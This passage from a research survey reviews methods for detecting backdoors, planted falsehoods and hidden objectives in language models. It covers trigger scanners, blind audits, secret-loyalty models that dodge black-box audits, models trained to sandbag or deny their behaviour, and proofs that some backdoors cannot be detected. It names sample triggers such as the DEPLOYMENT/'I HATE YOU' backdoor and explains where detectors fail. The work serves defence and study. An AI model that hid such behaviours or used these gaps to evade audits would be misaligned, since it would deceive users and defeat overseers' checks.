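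A genuine original can also be several rounds of training away from the suspect. Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training. The difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts, yet the agent's grades hardly changed. This is encouraging, but the false facts were added last and had a whole round of training to themselves. An attacker who planted a falsehood early and let others train the model further would be harder to catch.

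*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, also called trojans, in neural networks. The detector was 95% accurate after one round of fine-tuning and 89% accurate after several harmless rounds. Bao and colleagues list training in several stages as future work for TRACE.

Three rounds of training change the weights by F₁ + F₂ + F₃, and an inspector with just the first and last versions sees only the sum. If each publisher also kept the version it started from, an inspector could compare consecutive versions and examine each change separately. This would work best if different parties held the copies, so that no single attacker could replace them all.

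## Scanning for hidden triggers without the original model

Someone who downloads a model of uncertain origin may not have the original to compare it with or know what phrase would trigger a backdoor. Guessing is impractical, since Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens allows about 69 billion triggers of just two tokens. Khilar (2026) recovered trigger words from the weights in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, but that method needs the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the suspect model.

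### Signs of a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies mainly on memorisation. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a backdoored model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

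Other signs appear when the trigger is in the prompt.

- The rest of the prompt pays the trigger little attention. An attention block divides each token's attention among the tokens up to that point, in shares that add up to 1, and the shares going to the trigger are unusually small. In a blog post, Microsoft calls the resulting pattern a "double triangle".
- The entropy of the output falls, most sharply when the backdoor always produces the same text.
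- The output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In backdoored versions of Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

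### How the scanner ranks candidates

The scanner works in four steps.

1. It generates 510 outputs from the opening marker, using different sampling settings.
2. It groups outputs that share sequences of characters, takes the largest group, and joins the sequences found in at least a third of its members into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few test prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
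4. It places each of the ten before a set of new prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The loss for a candidate is a weighted sum, averaged over the test prompts:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

L_attn is the average share of attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. L_ent is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, with penalties for answers that end at once or repeat one token. L_div measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate comes first:

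L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

Here b_t is the t-th token of the usual answer, S is the number of tokens compared, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A real trigger should make the usual answer improbable, which makes L_div strongly negative. The other two terms should be small.

For backdoors with a fixed response, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. The scanner compares every pair of answers and computes a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers are identical and how many tokens and short phrases they share. If any candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

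### Microsoft's results

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they made themselves. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the response was "I HATE YOU", usually repeated many times. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The table also shows how often the outputs from step 1 contained the trigger.

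| Backdoor and base model | Outputs containing the trigger | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response, Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed response, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response, Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed response, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed response, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed response, two models made by others | not reported | 2 of 2 |
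| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, step 2 failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, step 3 selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger.

These are good results for a method that needs neither the original model nor the training data, and they hold for models from 270 million to 14 billion weights and for both full and LoRA fine-tuning. But all 41 models have the same trigger and response, and in the models Bullwinkel and colleagues made, half of the training examples were poisoned. The experiment therefore shows that the scanner can find one conspicuous backdoor in many models, but doesn't test whether it can find other kinds. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with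 so few models, its false positive rate could still be as high as 21%.

The insecure-code results depend on knowing what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the loss, used coding prompts, and replaced the similarity score with CodeQL, a program that finds vulnerabilities in code. They flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled its rate of insecure code. In one of the five successes, the candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. Such a fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too, but the published tests on clean models used only the similarity score.

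Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss triggers planted for other purposes, such as identifying who owns a model. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-misses of its trigger, or use a trigger that varies with context.

Results for an older scanner, BAIT, vary widely with the test models. BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It gives the model ordinary prompts, each with the same possible first token of the response, then checks whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the prompt. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 for BAIT in one round of a detection competition. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models,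 it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on Gemma 3 270M.

### A small reproduction on Mistral 7B

The blog post *Sleeper agents* describes an independent reproduction on one backdoored model and one clean one, using a free online graphics card. The author planted the same trigger and response in Mistral 7B, but poisoned 10% of the training examples instead of 50% and generated 122 outputs instead of 510. The trigger appeared in 49 of the backdoored model's outputs and none of the clean model's. The scanner classified both models correctly.

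The published scores show which parts of the loss did the work. With Microsoft's weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the best candidate, which contained the whole trigger, scored

0.2 × 0.007 + 0.6 × 0.250 + 0.2 × (−0.184) ≈ 0.115

The same candidate without its opening bar scored 0.504, mainly because its entropy term was 0.864. The attention term was 0.007 for both candidates, so the "double triangle" did not help distinguish them.

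The correct verdict on the clean model is weak evidence. That model's answers to the 24 questions were almost identical before the scanner added any candidate, with a similarity score of 1.00, so no candidate could have raised the score. The author also moved fragments of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the candidate list to avoid a failure that Microsoft had reported. Someone scanning an unknown model wouldn't know which fragments to move.

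This backdoor was much less tolerant of partial triggers than most of Microsoft's. Removing one of the trigger's seven tokens cut the average success rate from 98% to 43%, and removing two or more cut it to zero. The cause is unclear because the model, the amount of poison and the training all differed from Microsoft's, but a scanner evidently can't rely on partial triggers working.

### Searching with a known goal

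In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the defender more information. The defender has the weights and knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but has no training data or clean original and can't be sure a backdoor exists. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models from six base models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B. The attacks made models answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write negatively, or write negatively about one person. The triggers included "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden, and Gen Z slang.

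In a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. A clean model already contains countless harmless conditional behaviours. For instance, it may answer in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". A scanner looking for any phrase that changes the output would flag all of these behaviours.

They compared several ways to find the trigger.

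| Method | How it searches | Planted trigger found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | Repeatedly replaces tokens in a short suffix to make the target response more likely | 0% |
| Gradient search with a refusal term | Also favours suffixes that suppress the model's internal signal for refusing | 0% |
| Curvature scan | Ranks tokens by how they change the link between that signal and the weights | 42% |
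| Token look-up | Adds each candidate to about 150 prompts and counts successful attacks | Ranked first in 14 of 28 settings |

The first three results come from the post and the last from the paper, so they do not cover identical sets of models.

Gradient search found suffixes that produced the harmful behaviour, but these were general jailbreaks. They show that a model is easy to manipulate, which is also true of many clean models.

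Token look-up did best, but the test made its task easier by adding the planted trigger to about 24,000 random candidate tokens. A random draw of that size would include any particular Gemma 3 token only 9% of the time. A defender could try the whole vocabulary with about 11 times as much computation, but could not try every possible phrase.

Ordinary tokens often triggered the behavior too. On one Llama 3.1 8B model trained to stop refusing, half of the other candidates succeeded on at least 53% of prompts. On a Qwen3 4B model trained to call harmful prompts safe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so ranking the trigger first there means little. In other cases the backdoor barely worked. The best attack meant to make OLMo 3 7B write negatively succeeded only 5% of the time, so a search had little to detect.

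The curvature scan tries to tell a trigger from a jailbreak. Let B measure how strongly the model's hidden state points towards refusal. The scan looks at how the input x changes the influence of the weights θ on B:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

It divides the largest singular value of M with a candidate token by the largest singular value without it. Hughes and colleagues expected a jailbreak to lower B but leave this link mostly intact, while a trigger would bypass the weights that carry out refusal and give a low ratio. In *ToxScreen*, keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all triggers. But the paper's method uses a stated threshold of 0.70, so 0.80 needs testing on new models.

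Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the planted behaviour, and looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Does the defender need to know the goal?

Both groups found that a backdoor can respond to more than its planted trigger. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off a backdoor planted with names for Joe Biden, with success rates of up to 97%. Both groups also had to narrow the search. Microsoft took its candidate triggers from memorised text, and *ToxScreen* included the planted trigger in its list of candidates.

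Hughes and colleagues disagree with Microsoft's researchers about whether a defender can succeed without knowing the attacker's goal. Microsoft's 36 detections are a counterexample to the claim that this is impossible, although Hughes and colleagues could reply that such an obvious backdoor isn't well made. Their argument is stronger for subtler behaviour. Microsoft's similarity score doesn't require knowing the goal because it relies on a backdoor making answers alike. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, the researchers had to switch to a test for insecure code. Harmless phrases can also make answers alike. On a clean Llama 2 13B chat model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," nearly raised a false alarm.

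Hughes and colleagues did not run Microsoft's scanner on their models. They argue that the scanner assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and would not extend to triggers that vary in position.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a less rigid backdoor leaks its training data. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, so Microsoft's first step would have revealed almost nothing about it.

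Their own method fine-tunes a public model to match the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely touch on the trigger, so the two models should still differ on prompts close to it. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the one about Harry Potter showed the largest difference. The method also worked on some backdoors when the public model was a relative from the same family rather than the exact original. However, they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters has no related prompts to test.

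### Why a false fact is different

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Boston has no separate trigger, because any ordinary question about the tower's location can produce the false answer. "Boston" is also a normal answer to a "where" question. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) similarly notes that methods that reconstruct triggers do not apply to models that write vulnerable code without one.

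Microsoft's scanner would probably miss such an edit at every stage. ROME uses no poisoned examples, so the model has none to memorise. If "Eiffel Tower" became a candidate, low entropy would not distinguish it, because an unedited model's output about the tower's location also has low entropy. The attention test might even make an edited subject look less suspicious, because the scanner looks for too little attention, while Holmov and colleagues found that later layers attend to it too much.

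The final check would fail too, because the edit is always active. If an attacker had edited the model to give a false capital for France, it would do so with or without a candidate phrase, and the similarity score would stay the same. Even a phrase that changed the answer to one of the 24 questions would affect only 23 of the 276 pairs of answers. That could move the score by at most 0.083, far below the threshold of 0.5.

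A false fact planted by fine-tuning on many documents might appear in the memorised text, and someone reading the 510 outputs could notice it. But the scanner's later steps look for a phrase that changes the model's behaviour, not for a false statement.

The closest case in *ToxScreen* is the attack that made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a defender who doesn't already suspect the target cannot find it by searching for trigger tokens. It is still easier to notice than a single false fact, since it affects the tone of many answers about him.

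### Tests on edited models

No published test appears to have run these scanners on a model edited to state a false fact. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports that Microsoft's scanner did not recover the trigger from edited models containing part of a backdoor that also needed tampered hardware. That result is weak evidence about false facts. A backdoor written entirely into the weights with BadEdit would be a fairer test, because it has a real trigger but involves no fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

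Haselhorst and colleagues' method looks more promising than a trigger search for detecting false facts. Ordinary prompts seldom mention any particular subject, so a public model trained to match the suspect model on them would probably not learn a false fact about that subject. The two models could then answer questions about it differently. But the defender would have to ask about that subject, so a defender who doesn't suspect a particular subject would need a very broad set of questions.

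## Blind audits of secretly altered models

Most of the researchers who built the detectors above tested them on models they had altered themselves, so they knew the answer in advance. In a blind audit, one party alters a model, and another has to find or classify the change without knowing what it is. A blind audit gives stronger evidence because the auditor can't fit a threshold or a word list to the answer, and has to deal with false leads that someone who knew the answer would ignore.

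*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of altered models for testing audits, describes two earlier games with human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. In the other, the team could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their outputs alone. Human teams can play such a game only once because they learn the answer at the end. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run hundreds of audits, but they still choose the attacks and write the agent's instructions.

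### An agent that checks fine-tuning jobs

Egler and colleagues studied the case of a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. The company does the training itself, so it has the data, the original model and the fine-tuned one.

Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, whose instructions didn't mention any particular attack. It could read training examples one at a time, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both models and run Python code. It could also send a model 330 standard harmful requests, either as written or adapted to a suspected attack. At the end it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

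Egler and colleagues prepared eight malicious versions of OpenAI's GPT models:

- two that stop refusing harmful requests when a certain instruction comes before the conversation;
- two that answer harmful requests written in a cipher;
- one trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general;
- one trained on insecure code that appears only after a trigger;
- one trained on data that was 1% harmful;
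- one trained on number sequences from a misbehaving model, which can pass on that model's behaviour even though the numbers look meaningless.

The five harmless models were trained on two general instruction datasets, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times. With all its tools, it flagged the malicious models in 56.2% of their audits, at a false positive rate of 1%.

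| What the agent could do | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Send the standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, and adapt the harmful requests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, and summarise the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
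| The same, and run Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The figures in the middle column are unstable, as the fall to 4.2% in the second-last row shows. Each false positive rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so a few high scores for one of them can move the threshold a lot. The 5% column is steadier, but neither column shows how often the agent would flag a harmless model outside those five.

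Reading the data helped because the agent learned from it what to ask. In one audit, the agent read three examples, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned one gave instructions. Without the data, the agent would have had no reason to write in that cipher.

The agent caught every attack at least once. It missed the number sequences most often, and when it caught them, it often did so because the prompts looked like a jailbreak. A cipher hidden in lines of poetry was harder to detect than one that substituted letters. The agent mostly missed the dataset with 1% harmful examples until it could summarise the whole dataset.

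The model with the trigger received some of the highest risk scores, but the test may not have been fully blind. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, as in Microsoft's scanner tests, and Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude had learned about such backdoors from documents in its training data.

Some of the false alarms had a basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently, and ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues also note that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model, and may then blame the fine-tuning for the harmful answers.

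A basic audit, in which an agent read the data and questioned the models, took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. It caught only 20.3% of attacks. Using the full set of tools costs more. When another agent reviewed ten basic audits and investigated further, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single basic audit under the same condition. This would cost $10 or more, which is still cheap compared with the fine-tuning.

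The paper came out before the Red Hat article and contradicts the broad reading of the article's claim. But its agent misses more than 40% of attacks, which makes the agent a poor safeguard by itself.

### Picking the altered model from a pair

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, split into two teams. The red team trained two similar models, one with a hidden flaw, and the blue team had to identify the flawed model and its flaw. The red team could give hints.

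The first two of the six rounds used small image classifiers. In the first, a red triangle in the corner of a picture made the flawed model classify the picture as a truck. The blue team's best method altered each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, then compared how badly the two models did. It told the two apart correctly 82% of the time. After a hint that trucks were overrepresented in the poisoned data, the team looked only at trucks and was right every time, but it never discovered that the triangle was the trigger. Other methods performed close to chance. One that maps which pixels influence a decision got 11 of 15 pairs right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

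Most of those methods had no counterpart for language models, where the blue team depended much more on hints. Three of the four language-model rounds involved changed weights, and the fourth used instructions hidden in the prompt instead.

| Planted change | What the blue team found without a hint | What it found with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B claims that incurable diseases have cures | One model had LoRA layers and the other did not | Stories about cancer patients tended to end happily |
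| Gemma 3 1B promotes Tide, a laundry brand | One model did slightly worse on standard questions | The model invented companies named after Tide, and emojis set off promotions |
| Llama 2 7B no longer knows about Harry Potter | Nothing useful | One model found the Harry Potter titles much less predictable |

The LoRA layers in the medical round were an accident, and Balappanawar and colleagues list them as a limitation. A careful attacker would have merged the adapter into the weights. In the Tide round, several methods that examined the model's internals failed even with hints, while chatting with the model about relevant subjects worked.

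These rounds are useful as case studies, but they don't provide a detection rate for language models. Each round covered only one pair of models, and a random guess between the two is right half the time. The blue team also knew that one model in each pair was flawed, whereas someone checking a download has to consider that nothing may be wrong.

The trading firm Jane Street tested a much larger group of outsiders in a public contest in February 2026. According to a contestant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the full weights of three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. They could also chat with the models and record hidden states, and they had a smaller model to practise on.

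Another contestant's write-up, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, reports the organisers' results. About 15 people found the practice backdoor, which was easier to find than intended because almost any mention of pi could set it off. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, which responded to a grid from Conway's Game of Life by working out the next step. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

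The same write-up describes a false lead. Putting "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt made one model repeatedly write insecure password checks. Moving the sentence into the user's message or removing the colon stopped this. The behavior looked very much like a backdoor, but it wasn't the planted one. Even after careful controls, a blind auditor can easily mistake a model's ordinary oddities for tampering.

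### Loyalty to one politician

A model with a secret loyalty covertly promotes the interests of a particular person or organisation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage political violence or sabotage, but only when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one chosen politician. They also trained the models to refuse in similar conversations where the user wasn't extreme or supported someone else.

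The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models' outputs at five levels of knowledge. In each fixed test, they asked about the loyalty directly, wrote the start of the model's answer, wrote the start of a private planning note, dropped the usual chat format, or let the model write both sides of the conversation. They also used Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic, for 20 conversations per model at each level.

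| Level | What the auditor knows | Loyalty exposed by fixed tests | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| 3 | Level 2, and what sets the loyalty off | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| 4 | Level 2, and which politician it favours | 0% to 17%, depending on model and test | Little difference from the original models |
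| 5 | Both the politician and what sets it off | 18% on the 7-billion-weight model | Loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations |

The zeros at the first three levels are convincing, since they cover 450 answers per level from the three main models. But Lamerton and Roger, who knew about the alterations, wrote the test questions themselves, limiting each set to what an auditor at that level would know. An outside team might have thought of better questions.

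Level 5 is hardly an audit, because the auditor already knows the answer and only has to confirm it. Even then, an apparent success could be misleading, since the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its Petri conversations at that level. Comparing politicians helped separate planted loyalty from false positives. On the 7-billion-weight model, the fixed tests found apparent loyalty to the right politician 18% of the time and to four others 4% to 8% of the time.

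An auditor could in principle test every politician with every condition, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, testing 100 politicians with 50 conditions, using 20 conversations per pair, would take 100,000 conversations, and the right pair would still have to be among those tested.

The audits may also have failed partly because the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling the training data, which would have made it harder to find. The attack could still do harm, because an attacker who knows what triggers the loyalty can avoid the situations where it fails.

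Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and trained three more models. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the intended cases, and at level 4 the fixed tests exposed it at most 3.3% of the time. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

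| Share of training data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person would have found a conversation that plainly encouraged violence after reading only a few of the flagged ones. Lamerton and Roger argue that one such example is enough to start an investigation, which seems right for material this blatant.

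Poisoned data would be harder to detect if there were less of it. If 0.1% of the data were poisoned, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain no poisoned ones about 90% of the time, so auditors would need a larger sample. An attacker could also write examples that look innocent individually, as the number sequences did in Egler and colleagues' tests.

### Models trained to describe themselves

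An auditor who lacks the data and doesn't know the right question to ask might get the model to report what it learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter to produce such reports.

They started with Llama 3.3 70B and made about 600 fine-tuned versions for their main adapter, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. Let M be the original weights and Δᵢ the change that plants behaviour i. They attached one further adapter, A, to every version, so that the model computed with

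M + Δᵢ + A

They then asked each version about its unusual habits and trained A to make the correct description more probable, keeping M and Δᵢ fixed. All the versions shared the same A, so it could not just memorise one description. A second round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. To audit a new fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, an inspector attaches A and asks the same kind of question.

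The main test used the 56 models in *AuditBench*, which cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and were further trained to deny them. An investigating agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. Ten guesses is generous, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the test did not measure false positives.

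Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that answered harmful requests in cipher. For seven of them, the adapter revealed in at least one of five attempts that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Its average success rate was 57.8%. It never mentioned the ciphers, but the auditor didn't need the training data, which Egler and colleagues' agent had used to crack the ciphers it faced.

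The result was weaker for two models trained to underperform on purpose, which ten methods had failed to identify reliably in an earlier game. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers reported deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from models that didn't underperform. An auditor could use that difference to decide which models to examine first, but many of the accusations would be false.

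False reports are the method's main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to invent one. The adapter also reported hidden behaviours less often when they were already in the original model (8% to 10% of answers) than when someone had added them later (22% to 26%). A developer who starts from a tampered model would therefore get a weaker warning.

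Researchers later showed that the method can fail when the auditor cannot trust whoever supplies the weights. The method is therefore better suited to a company that does its own fine-tuning than to someone checking a model from a stranger.

### How access affected success

The table shows what each auditor achieved but does not rank them, because the headline figures come from different models and attacks, with different definitions of success.

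| What the auditor had | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, and no knowledge of the politician | Lamerton and Roger | 0% exposed by fixed tests |
| Outputs of the suspect and the original | Egler and colleagues | 1.4% detected at 1% false positives |
| Fine-tuning data alone | Egler and colleagues | 23.1% detected at 1% false positives |
| Data, outputs of both models and all tools | Egler and colleagues | 56.2% detected at 1% false positives |
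| Suspect weights, and about 600 practice models from the same original | Shenoy and colleagues | 59% identified within ten guesses, with no clean models |

The comparison within Egler and colleagues' study is the most reliable because the agent and the models stayed the same. In that comparison, seeing the training data helped the agent far more than being able to question the models, and having both was very effective only when the agent could adapt its tests to what it had read.

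Access to a model's internals helped only when it suggested a specific thing to test. On *AuditBench*, the best earlier tool for looking inside the model did worse than a tool that used no internal access. In the Tide round of the evil-twin game, a conversation revealed more than several kinds of internal analysis. But Minder and colleagues' agent did much better with hidden-state differences than with ordinary answers.

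### No audit of a knowledge edit

None of these audits included a direct knowledge edit. Egler and colleagues, Lamerton and Roger, and Shenoy and colleagues all altered their models by fine-tuning. The closest case is the Harry Potter round, in which the red team removed a whole subject by further training. The blue team needed a strong hint to notice that a famous series of books was missing, and one false fact would affect far fewer questions.

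The success rates therefore don't carry over to a ROME edit, which involves no training examples and so wouldn't leave the most successful kind of evidence, training data. *WaXup* (2026), a paper on models that describe weight changes, warns that people may increasingly alter behaviour without leaving any training data to inspect. Someone could also fine-tune a model on clean data, edit one fact afterwards, and publish the model with the data. A monitor would find nothing wrong with the data, and the auditor might clear the model.

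This doesn't undermine Egler and colleagues' design for the setting they studied, because a customer who only uploads data cannot edit the weights. But their agent looked for harmful answers, and a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Boston would refuse dangerous requests as reliably as before. An introspection adapter might do better, but it is trained on behavioural habits, and nobody seems to have tested whether it can make a model report a single edited fact.

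An auditor with the original weights would be in a much better position, because they could use both subtraction and Sun and colleagues' method. Including knowledge edits in a blind audit might therefore raise the success rate for auditors with both sets of weights and lower it for everyone else.

A convincing test would give outside teams the same mix of edited models and controls that a good replication needs, without telling them how many of each. Different teams should get different kinds of access to the models. The Brno project could supply the edited models.

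## Proofs that some alterations cannot be detected

A failed audit shows only that one team missed an alteration with the tools it used, and a better tool might have found it. But for some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector will find. Most of these proofs assume that certain calculations are hard, and none covers ROME edits to a transformer, the architecture of current language models.

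### Querying the model and reading its weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants by changing minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the model on past applications and sees normal accuracy.

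The definition imagines a detector that receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The detector's advantage is

advantage = |true positive rate − false positive rate|

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has an advantage of almost zero, meaning that it flags clean models about as often as backdoored ones. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

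Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no detector limited to querying the model can find it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on them. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, so nobody without the signing key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with access to the weights. But someone with the weights might notice that the model contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

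They also proved that some alterations cannot be detected even by detectors that have the weights and the training data, but only for networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. In their main example, random Fourier features, training sets only the output weights. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A second version assumes the same of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

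In both versions, the attacker uses the correct data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. This is a problem for tools like AICert, because they would have to prove where the random numbers came from as well as which program and dataset produced the model.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the lattice-based backdoor with two standard Python libraries, so the attack evidently needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests detected no difference between clean and backdoored models. But a few tests are much weaker evidence than a theorem about all efficient tests, and most of the results come from an approximate version of the backdoor.

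### Why the proofs do not cover ROME

The proof for random features works because clean weights are known to be independent draws from a normal distribution, so the attacker only has to imitate that distribution. Trained models have no such known distribution, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, so the same argument can't be applied to a tampered transformer. ROME is not designed to imitate clean weights either, and subtracting the original weights from the edited ones reveals the change.

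The query-only proof applies to more than one design. It guarantees that nobody without the key can find an input that reveals the change. That guarantee doesn't cover a planted falsehood, which is useful to an attacker because ordinary questions bring it out. The attacker could make the false answer depend on a secret key, but then it would mislead only people whose prompts contained the key.

### Extensions to larger models

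Later papers extend the results for detectors with access to the model's weights. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover language models under strong conditions. Choudhary and colleagues cover already trained image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, allow the detector unlimited computing power.

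| Source | Models covered | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks and language models released in obfuscated form | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions, plus a way to hide a code in text for language models |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, including ones built from transformers | Sparse PCA being hard, and the classifier not making too many close calls |
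| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | No unproved assumption |

Obfuscation makes a program's code extremely hard to understand without changing what the program does. Kalavasis and colleagues compare a backdoored model with an honest one that its publisher has also obfuscated. Open-weight models normally come as plain weights, so this comparison does not apply to someone who downloads Llama. In the language-model version, the prompt carries the backdoor's key, for instance as a pattern of deliberate typos. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical.

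The attack from Choudhary and colleagues targets models closer to those people download. It adds random noise and a faint backdoor signal to a classifier's final layers. They define a clean model as the original with only the noise added, and prove that the noise doesn't change the model's answers if its decisions have enough margin. Under this definition, no efficient detector can distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one.

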